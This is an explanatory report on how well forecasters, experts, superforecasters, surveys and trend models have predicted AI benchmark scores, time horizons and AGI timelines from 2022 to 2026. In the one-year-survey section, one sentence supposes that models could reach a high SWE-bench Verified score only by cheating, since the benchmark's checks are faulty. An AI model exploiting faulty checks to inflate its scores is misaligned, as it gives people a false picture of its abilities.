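One participant thought that Hypermind's forecasters knew less about AI, and that the least informed of them made lower forecasts because they saw the current scores on the page. The same person stayed out of the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score, which some insiders knew many months before the public did.

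### Was Steinhardt right for the right reasons?

Steinhardt had also published a list of the improvements he expected on MATH, so he could check his reasoning as well as his numbers. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper, reported the 69.6% score using a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics. Steinhardt then estimated how much each change had contributed.

| Source of improvement on MATH | Points expected in July 2022 | Points estimated afterwards |
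|---|---|---|
| A better method than voting for choosing among answers | 8, possibly 25 | None that counted |
| Further training on more mathematical text | About 5 | −1 |
| Better written-out reasoning | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | 8 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 4, if anyone tried it | 4 |
| A larger model | About 2 | 5 |
| More general training data | Not on the list | 2 |

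The estimates add up to 18 points, slightly less than the actual rise of 19.3. The largest is for a step that OpenAI's researchers took for convenience. They had the model write solutions, then trained it on the ones that reached the right answer so that it would set out its work in a consistent format. Steinhardt suspects this also made the model better at mathematics, because a similar technique had raised scores on an easier test from 74% to 82%.

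He had forgotten that a new model might come with more general training data and had not considered that it could be worse than the old one in some respect. Minerva's extra training used 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas OpenAI's used 1.5 billion.

The two columns agree fairly well, but this supports Steinhardt's reasoning less than it seems to. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training data, so he had to guess at the contributions, and for some he reused the estimates behind his original forecast. His reasoning on MMLU is easier to check. He had expected general improvements in language models to matter most, and GPT-4 set the record without any training aimed at the test.

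Where the MATH result fell in Steinhardt's forecast also depended on the contest's rules. OpenAI's researchers found a better method for choosing among answers, which added about 10 points, but the gain didn't count because they had trained the method on data that the rules excluded. With those points, the score would have been about 80%, near the 70th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast instead of the 41st.

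In August 2023, after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% from a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Readers disagreed about whether such a result would have been eligible. One said that a clarification from early 2022 had ruled out calculators, while another found no such rule in the wording of the Metaculus question. Steinhardt had listed calculators among the possible improvements and gave about a 50% chance that someone would try one. He would also decide unclear cases, an arrangement he called "a bit sketchy", although he expected few of them.

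### The Metaculus AI Progress tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of forecasts from Metaculus. The 111 questions had deadlines from six months to more than six years away, and 69 of them had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked the percentile of the combined forecast at which each answer fell. If forecasters are unbiased, the answers should be spread evenly over the percentiles. The 69 answers were spread evenly enough that he found no evidence of bias.

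The tournament's forecasts seemed unbiased overall because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. A breakdown by question type showed that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, but that could have been chance. With a larger share of benchmark questions, the tournament might well have shown that forecasters underestimated progress overall.

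Prieto doubts that all the measures can support the conclusion that AI improves surprisingly fast on tests while interest and real-world effects lag behind. One set of questions concerned the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. As far as he can tell, these machines mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest lack the graphics chips typically used for AI. The number of papers published in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. Lifland, who finished 15th, similarly thought the tournament mostly tested skill at extending trends. He had lost points in at least one round by ignoring the seasonal pattern in paper counts.

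Prieto also points out that most of the forecasts resolved before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A lag between test scores and attention in 2021 or 2022 is therefore weak evidence about the years that followed. No one else had thoroughly checked his calculations.

The forecasts weren't very accurate. Metaculus scores this kind of question by how much probability a forecaster put near the true answer, and treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. About 70% of the tournament forecasts scored above zero. The tournament average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. The prize money evidently didn't raise accuracy to the site's average, although Prieto allows that the questions may have been harder. Forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead.

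None of the biggest misses involved a last-minute surprise like Minerva. When forecasters expected too much, the true value fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th. So they could also be badly overconfident about rapid growth.

An earlier Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020 did better. Its participants, a mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts, averaged 1.77 on the same scale with no sign of bias. Only 11 of their resolved questions were of this type, which is too few to tell whether expertise made the difference.

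### Incentives and small samples

People seem to forecast better when they enter a contest than when they give an opinion in passing. In 2022, Steinhardt had the impression that AI researchers underestimated progress even more than the paid forecasters did. A year later, he found that researchers who had entered formal forecasts did better than generalist forecasters. He thinks this is partly because researchers who volunteer a forecast are more likely to be right. He also suspects that people put more effort into a formal forecast with a little money attached than into the hallway conversations that gave him his earlier impression.

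Prizes are usually small. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, observes that forecasting platforms pay little or nothing, so participants spend little time on each question. Prizes can also discourage people from sharing what they know. Lifland complained about this at Hypermind, where one person's winnings reduced everyone else's. He posted his reasoning anyway, but few others did.

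Sempere also worries about habits that forecasters pick up from short-run questions. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it will take 50 years on average to occur, and until then people who say 0% will have a better record than people who say 2%. A platform that selects forecasters by their past scores may therefore favor those who expect little to change. Hypermind's crowd wasn't that extreme on MATH, but such a habit could help explain why its range stopped so far short of 50%.

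A more basic limitation is that Steinhardt's two reviews cover only six results, four of them from MATH and MMLU. The 2023 records on both benchmarks came from GPT-4. If OpenAI had kept it private until July of that year, both scores would probably have been lower, and Steinhardt and the Metaculus users might have seemed too optimistic.

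## Experts and superforecasters in tournaments and panels, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022, the month Google published Minerva's score, the Forecasting Research Institute opened a much larger test of forecasters, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). It ran until October and had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical and economic questions. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or other threats to humanity.

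The institute asked 172 questions, with deadlines from a few years away to the end of the century. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes four stages in which participants refined their forecasts, partly in teams. They could win prizes for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Because the long-run questions would not resolve in time to award prizes, the institute rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers to them. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October, four months after Minerva's result and a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

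### Four AI results

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI results.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score that AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score that AI reached on QuALITY, a test of questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
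| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The benchmark figures are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. If so, the four results fell at about the 91st, 93rd, 80th and 98th percentiles of the superforecasters' expectations, and at the 79th, 75th, 57th and 91st of the experts'. Both groups' medians were too low every time, but only the Olympiad result fell outside a 90% range, and only for the superforecasters. If the results were independent, all four would land above the median by chance one time in 16. Here it would happen more often, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all four. The experts' record is therefore compatible with decent calibration and some bad luck.

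The superforecasters' record is harder to defend. They had less excuse than Hypermind's crowd, because Minerva's result was public while they were still revising.

The experts' better forecasts may come from very few people. Hadshar counts 5 and 9 AI experts on two other tournament questions, both about the arrival of general AI, compared with about 30 superforecasters. In a group that small, one enthusiast can shift the average considerably.

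Specialists also expected more progress than the generalists did in climate technology, but their forecasts there were less accurate. The experts' median forecast for the price of green hydrogen in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median was 60 times the true amount and the superforecasters' was 32 times. So the AI experts may have done better partly because specialists tend to expect rapid progress in the technologies they study, and AI did progress rapidly. Over all the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

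### Why "no change" did well

Individual participants did not beat two forecasting rules that require no expertise. The no-change forecast predicts that a quantity will stay the same, and trend extrapolation predicts that it will keep changing at its recent rate. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which did not happen.

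The no-change rule does badly on AI benchmarks. In October 2022 it would have predicted that the best MATH score would stay at about 50%, but the score reached 90% by June 2024. A few misses like that have little effect on an average over 38 questions. In an invented example, the no-change forecast has an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.05 on 34 quiet questions and 0.90 on four AI questions, which gives 0.14 overall. A forecaster who understands AI better and scores 0.60 on those four questions, but hedges on the quiet ones and scores 0.12, ends up with a worse overall score of 0.17. A good general record is therefore weak support for someone who dismisses predictions of AI progress.

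The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

### Four months of argument

The tournament's designers also wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that they mostly could not. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

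Discussion brought the superforecasters closer to one another. The spread of their predicted dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%. The superforecasters did worse than the experts on the benchmarks, so their growing agreement was not a sign that they knew more.

Discussion seems to have made forecasts less accurate on one question, which asked how much developers would spend by 2024 on the most expensive training run (the computation that produces a model). The experts began far above the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after discussion. One argument for low figures was that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. The superforecasters ended at $35 million and the experts at $60 million, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, which also cites Epoch AI's estimate that spending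 at the time was $60 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* acknowledged in 2023 that the tournament's forecast for 2024 was already wrong.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. It compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found that all the correlations were close to zero. An earlier result had hinted in the superforecasters' favor, since the participants who best predicted other people's answers also gave the lowest probabilities of an AI catastrophe, but accuracy about real events showed no such link. However, 38 questions, few of them about AI, are not many for ranking 169 people, so the comparison could have missed a modest link.

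Some of the long-run answers contradict each other. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so before 2100, which should be at least as likely. Superforecasters and AI experts also disagreed on a question that will be settled in 2030. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the AI experts gave 9%.

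Forecasters can also misjudge AI's current and near-term abilities. In a 2025 study of AI and biological risk, biosecurity experts and superforecasters expected AI to match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in about 2030. A model had already done so by the time the study came out. Forecasters could not have extrapolated a trend without first giving AI systems the test, so the error reflects a lack of measurement as well as a poor sense of how fast AI was improving.

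### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which will put new questions to the same people every month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the name by finishing a year in the top 2% of a US intelligence agency's forecasting tournament. Participants' pay depends partly on their accuracy. The median expert spends 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spends 90 minutes.

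Most of the experts on the institute's lists did not take part. Only 57 of the 1,640 people from the AI industry and 66 of the 773 economists completed a survey. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers so that the sample resembled the original lists, and the main results stayed the same. But weighting can correct only for characteristics the institute could observe. If the people busiest building new models are the least likely to fill in a monthly survey, the panel will lack some of what they know.

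The panel's expert groups mostly agreed with one another. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. These results offer little support for the common idea that economists doubt AI progress and industry people exaggerate it. Superforecasters also mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, they usually expected less progress.

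### LEAP's first checkable forecasts

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panelists predicted the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

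The test had only 15 problems, though, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. When the survey opened, the four best models had each solved one, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, two of which no model had solved before. With so few problems, a 95% interval for its success rate on problems of this kind runs from about 15% to 58%. The experts clearly underestimated the score, but a few lucky solutions could account for much of the gap. They should have allowed for that luck, because the question was about the best score of any model, and with many models and several problem sets, some model is likely to get a lucky score.

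The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives forecasts of METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than the 50% usually quoted. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours.

| Forecast (median) | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
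| Year in which the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and within half an hour of the other two medians.

The experts' figure for 2026 implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, whereas METR's 50% horizon doubled more than four times in the 14 months to May 2026. The experts' date for the 8-hour horizon implies much slower growth. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about one and a quarter doublings, and the median expert allowed at least three years for it. The two medians may come from different people, so it's possible that no single expert held both views, but as a group the experts expected growth to slow sharply right after 2026.

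The panel's mathematics forecast became outdated even faster. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath's easier tiers by 2030, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the harder Tier 4 in September 2026, so AI has almost certainly passed 75% on the easier tiers, more than four years early. Part of the forecast's error comes from a change in the test, since a score of 75% might have been impossible until Epoch AI corrected the faulty problems.

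Superforecasters no longer consistently predict slower AI progress than experts do. They expect AI to reach the 8-hour horizon two years earlier than the experts do, and their median year for AGI, if it arrives this century, is 2047, compared with the experts' 2050. In 2022, their forecast for "advanced AI", which was defined differently, was 2060, compared with the experts' 2046. Since the panel began, they have also raised their estimate of AI's eventual impact about twice as much as the experts have. They seem to have learned from their earlier errors, but their new forecasts can't be checked yet.

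### A vote share reported as a probability

In the first LEAP survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance for the slow one. Some summaries of this widely repeated result dropped "most closely resemble" and wrongly gave 23% as the chance that the rapid scenario would happen.

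The blogger titotal and another critic on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed a deeper problem: the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030. Someone nearly certain that 30% of the panel would pick the slow scenario should answer 30%, and so should someone who thought 30% was only the most likely figure. Neither answer is the probability that progress will be slow. Similarly, if a candidate is forecast to get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning isn't necessarily 55% and might well be much higher.

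The institute accepted the criticism and corrected its text in November 2025 to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say that the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. It had asked experts to predict the panel's later vote because no statistic could settle which of the three scenarios the world most resembled, but a vote could. The answers therefore can't be compared with a company leader's prediction of human-level AI by 2027, a comparison the white paper had made. The forecasts of test scores and time horizons are unaffected, because those questions were about the quantities themselves.

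### When will AI forecast as well as superforecasters?

Panelists also predicted when AI would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark for predicting events that have not yet happened. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. These figures come from *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, in which Good Judgment objects to calling the superforecasters "bullish". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It found that many who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little.

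In October 2025, the institute made its own forecast by extending AI's recent improvement on ForecastBench in a straight line. It projected parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, the superforecasters would show a lead at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A lead small enough to be chance does not prove equality, and the institute notes that the margins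 of error are wide. Still, if the claim is roughly right, the straight line did better than the median forecast of any of the three groups.

ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. It generates "dataset" questions automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and AI systems had matched superforecasters on these by May. It takes "market" questions from forecasting platforms, and these tend to need more judgment. In July, Cassi's system became the first from a named developer to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

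Good Judgment replied in *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the superforecasters last took part in July 2024, mostly alone and with little chance to update. AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment for difficulty to compare their forecasts with the superforecasters'. This objection is strong, and the institute concedes that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also points to evidence from randomized trials that superforecasters do better in teams, so ForecastBench measures them below their best. The point about teams matters for the claim that AI can replace a forecasting service, but much less for the claim that AI forecasts as well as a very good individual.

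The company also doubts that the market questions test judgment, citing one about whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, which a sports database can settle. That criticism is less convincing, because a database can settle a question after the event but may be little help in forecasting it. The worry about copying market prices is better founded. The institute had earlier found that forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. If newer systems also rely on these prices, part of their accuracy comes from the people who set them.

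Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times comparison of forecasts of US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. The company reports that superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a cut in September 2025, when the market's estimate was in the low 90s. The superforecasters were right, but their Brier score of 0 was only slightly better than the market's, which was less than 0.01, and a single decision can't show who forecasts better.

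Metaculus has compared its top forecasters, known as Pros, with AI systems on the same questions. In four quarterly tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, a team of Pros beat a team of the best bots by 11, 9, 18 and 20 points on the site's scale of relative accuracy. Only the second result could plausibly be chance, and the lead showed no sign of shrinking over the year. But the bots in those tournaments are now well over a year old. In May 2026 the site's running leaderboard still had the Pros ahead of individual models, and extending the trend in a straight line suggested that models would match the Pros in about June 2027.

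That leaderboard tests fairly simple bots, while ForecastBench also accepts elaborate systems such as Cassi's, so both organisations could be right about what they measured. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. If they answer the same questions as the AI systems, the comparison will no longer depend on a two-year-old baseline. Good Judgment would still object unless the superforecasters could work in teams and revise their forecasts as news came in.

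## One-year surveys, trend models and scenarios

AI Digest, a website that publishes AI explainers and demonstrations, let anyone answer its survey about 2025, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute chose its experts by their credentials. AI Digest's respondents predicted benchmark scores fairly well. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, and most of the 421 respondents found it through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

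| Question about the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in Python projects) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, original tiers | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
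| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the score of the code that a system starts with and 1 that of a strong human solution.)

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the result. Depending on the benchmark, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, with an average of 81% across the five. That is almost perfect calibration, and much better than the Hypermind crowd's in 2022. However, the 421 respondents were forecasting only five results, all from one year, on tests whose scores tend to rise together.

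### Why some of the one-year forecasts missed

The combined FrontierMath forecast of 40% looks more accurate than it was because two errors nearly cancelled. Three weeks into the survey, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%, which was already above the median forecast at that point (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The median before the announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median after it was about 10 points too high.

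Cybench had the largest forecast error of the benchmarks. Respondents expected the best score to rise 27 points, from 35% to 62%, but it reached 82%. The organisers had given them the 35% figure, unaware that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The same rise from 45% would have given 72%, so the outdated figure explains at most half of the error. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents had written. Some respondents had ignored the existing trend, and many thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test. Anthropic itself reported the 82% score, for solving 32 of 39 tasks.

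Respondents' forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Some reasoned that companies were training hard for this test, and that scores usually climb quickly to the maximum once they start to rise. Some also used as a baseline the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3, which the organisers refused to count because they understood it to be the best of five attempts. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were right, but models probably could not reach 88% without cheating because of the benchmark's faulty checks.

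The OSWorld result is hard to judge. The benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting value and the result come from rather different tests.

Respondents did less well on questions about how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that its rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three questions resolved yes. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to support a firm conclusion. The resolution of the weapons question is also debatable. OpenAI changed its rating scale in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the next month that they would be unable to resolve the question.

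Respondents made their largest error on revenue. They expected it to grow 3.4-fold, but the starting value of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for December 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Growing 3.4-fold from there would have given about $22 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern.

### Short and long timelines

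In this survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores for the next year than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On the benchmark questions, the first group had a mean accuracy score of −0.014 and the second had 0.059, on a scale where individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time.

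One reason is that people can agree about benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. He and Eli Lifland disagree mainly about how much progress towards it a high benchmark score indicates. A one-year survey can't settle that dispute, even if its forecasts of scores are accurate.

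Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that helped run the survey and is known for predicting very fast progress. He kept his own rank anonymous because he decided how the questions resolved and chose the scoring method. Three colleagues who published their ranks came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Compared with other participants, they did best on Cybench and public concern. Their weakest questions were SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, where they predicted too much progress.

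### Forecasts for 2026

A second survey closed in January 2026, and its questions resolve at the end of the year. One question is about the doubling time of METR's time horizon. Traders in a matching Manifold market, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, gave about a 70% chance that the doubling time would be under four and a half months.

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, published detailed forecasts for 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast, which mostly continued the recent trend, was that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise from 154 to 169. That forecast looks good, since GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September.

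She also listed five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones she put at about 20%. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave interim results. Among the easier tasks, AI systems had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and could probably make a simple visual novel. It was unclear whether they could plan a child's birthday party, and a coherent four-minute video had not yet appeared.

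Nobody had shown an AI doing four of the five harder tasks, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. The fifth was writing a publishable mathematics paper. AI systems had found new proofs that might deserve publication, but critics doubted that the systems could explain the proofs well enough.

Cotra felt that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected, but her tally was less dramatic. She had expected AI systems to complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and by mid-August they had completed about three of the easier ones and perhaps one of the harder ones. She warns that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favors AI systems, and that she relied heavily on two AI models to help her judge the tasks.

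Her forecast for METR's 50% time horizon looked too low within weeks. She had predicted 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours, but by February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she raised her December guess to more than 100 hours, if it could be measured at all.

### METR's trend as a forecast

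Cotra had started from the trend that METR published in March 2025, when it found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR also saw signs of faster growth in 2024, but had little data for it. Starting from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, the two possible trends can be written as

horizon after *m* months = 1 hour × 2^(*m*/7), or 1 hour × 2^(*m*/4)

and compared with METR's later estimates.

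| System | Months later | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 | 1.8 hours | 2.8 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 2.4 hours | 4.8 hours | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 3.3 hours | 8 hours | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 4 hours | 11 hours | at least 16 hours |

The long-run trend was much too slow. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the bottom of that range is well above the 3.3 hours projected from the long-run trend. The projection from the four-month trend falls inside the interval. Extending the most recent part of the curve therefore worked much better than relying on the longer record, which is usually the more cautious choice.

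The choice of trend matters more as the forecast gets longer. A month of working time is about 167 hours, or 7.4 doublings from one hour. The seven-month trend reaches that length in mid-2029 and the four-month trend in August 2027.

Both trends may be poor guides to tasks that long. Cotra points out that people nearly always divide a year-long software project into smaller pieces, though they can rarely split an hour of debugging between colleagues. If AI systems can divide work this way, a system that reliably completes two-week tasks might be able to work through projects of almost any length, and the measured horizon would rise sharply. She doubts this will fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

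Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the trend instead overstates what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and argues that the tasks it completes there are much shorter than METR's chart implies. He finds that the length of tasks AI can complete with 80% success in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's trend would predict. The trend may still hold for METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic checks, but his finding counts against using it to predict when AI will do a researcher's job.

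### Biological Anchors

Some longer-range forecasts have been too slow and others too fast. The best-known forecast of the early 2020s, also by Cotra, now looks too slow. Her 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated when AI developers would be able to afford enough computation to train an AGI.

Cotra first estimated how much computation the training would need. Nobody knew, so she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. She then estimated how much computation was available and how fast that amount was growing. GPT-3, the leading model of the time, had taken about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train. Spending on computation was rising, its price was falling, and better algorithms were getting more out of each operation. Multiplying these three trends gives the growth of *effective compute*, the amount of computation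 that would have been needed to get the same result with the old algorithms.

The third step finds the date when the two meet:

years to wait = log(computation needed ÷ computation available) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her with getting the hardest parts right. She expected progress to come largely from more computation, which many of her critics doubted, and her forecasts of spending and prices were close to the actual figures. Her main error was assuming that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. Epoch AI later estimated the gain at about 200% a year, a threefold improvement.

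How much this matters can be seen by supposing that AGI needs a trillion times as much computation as GPT-3, and that the computation itself grows 3.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. With Cotra's 30%, the yearly growth factor is 3.6 × 1.3 = 4.7, and the wait is 18 years. With 200%, the factor is 10.8 and the wait is 12 years. (Her actual model was more complicated, and also ignored the fact that companies would let training runs last longer.)

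Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed a slower rate for AGI because she thought that researchers improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test. Her reasoning was sensible, but the adjustment moved her estimate further from the actual rate. In the example above, the unadjusted figure would have given a wait of 15 years, so the adjustment accounts for nearly half of the six-year difference.

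Later research found that the measured rate of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. By 2019, matching a 2012 image classifier was easy, and researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains available for that task. Far more gains remained to be found in building the best language models.

In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. By then, Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and serious estimates now run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave 2050 in spring 2026, which is outside that range.

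No one can yet score the model's predicted date for AGI. The model's growth assumptions have been tested, and correcting them makes the date earlier. The date is still unreliable because the amount of computation that AGI needs is as much a guess as it was in 2020.

### Grading AI 2027

AI 2027, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. In the scenario, a fictional company automates its coding, then its research, and reaches superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the group's early 2026 review, concludes that progress on the measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

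One way to measure the world's pace against a scenario's is to divide the time the scenario took to reach a milestone by the time the world took. In AI 2027, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation had reached that by October, after six months, so by this measure the world moved at about 2/6, or 33%, of the scenario's pace. For a test score, it can be simpler to compare gains over the same period. The scenario has SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, or 19% of the scenario's gain. The two methods give the same percentage only when progress is linear.

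At 65% of the scenario's pace, its rapid final stage would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The scenario has that stage beginning 21 months after publication and ending 33 months after it, and dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months. The AI Futures Project then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030. Both estimates assume that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace.

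The overall grade depends on how the predictions are averaged. The group averaged within categories and then across them, which gave 58–66%, depending on the kind of average. Counting every prediction equally, as others might have done, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, and the group reasonably thought that this was a poor reason to raise the overall grade.

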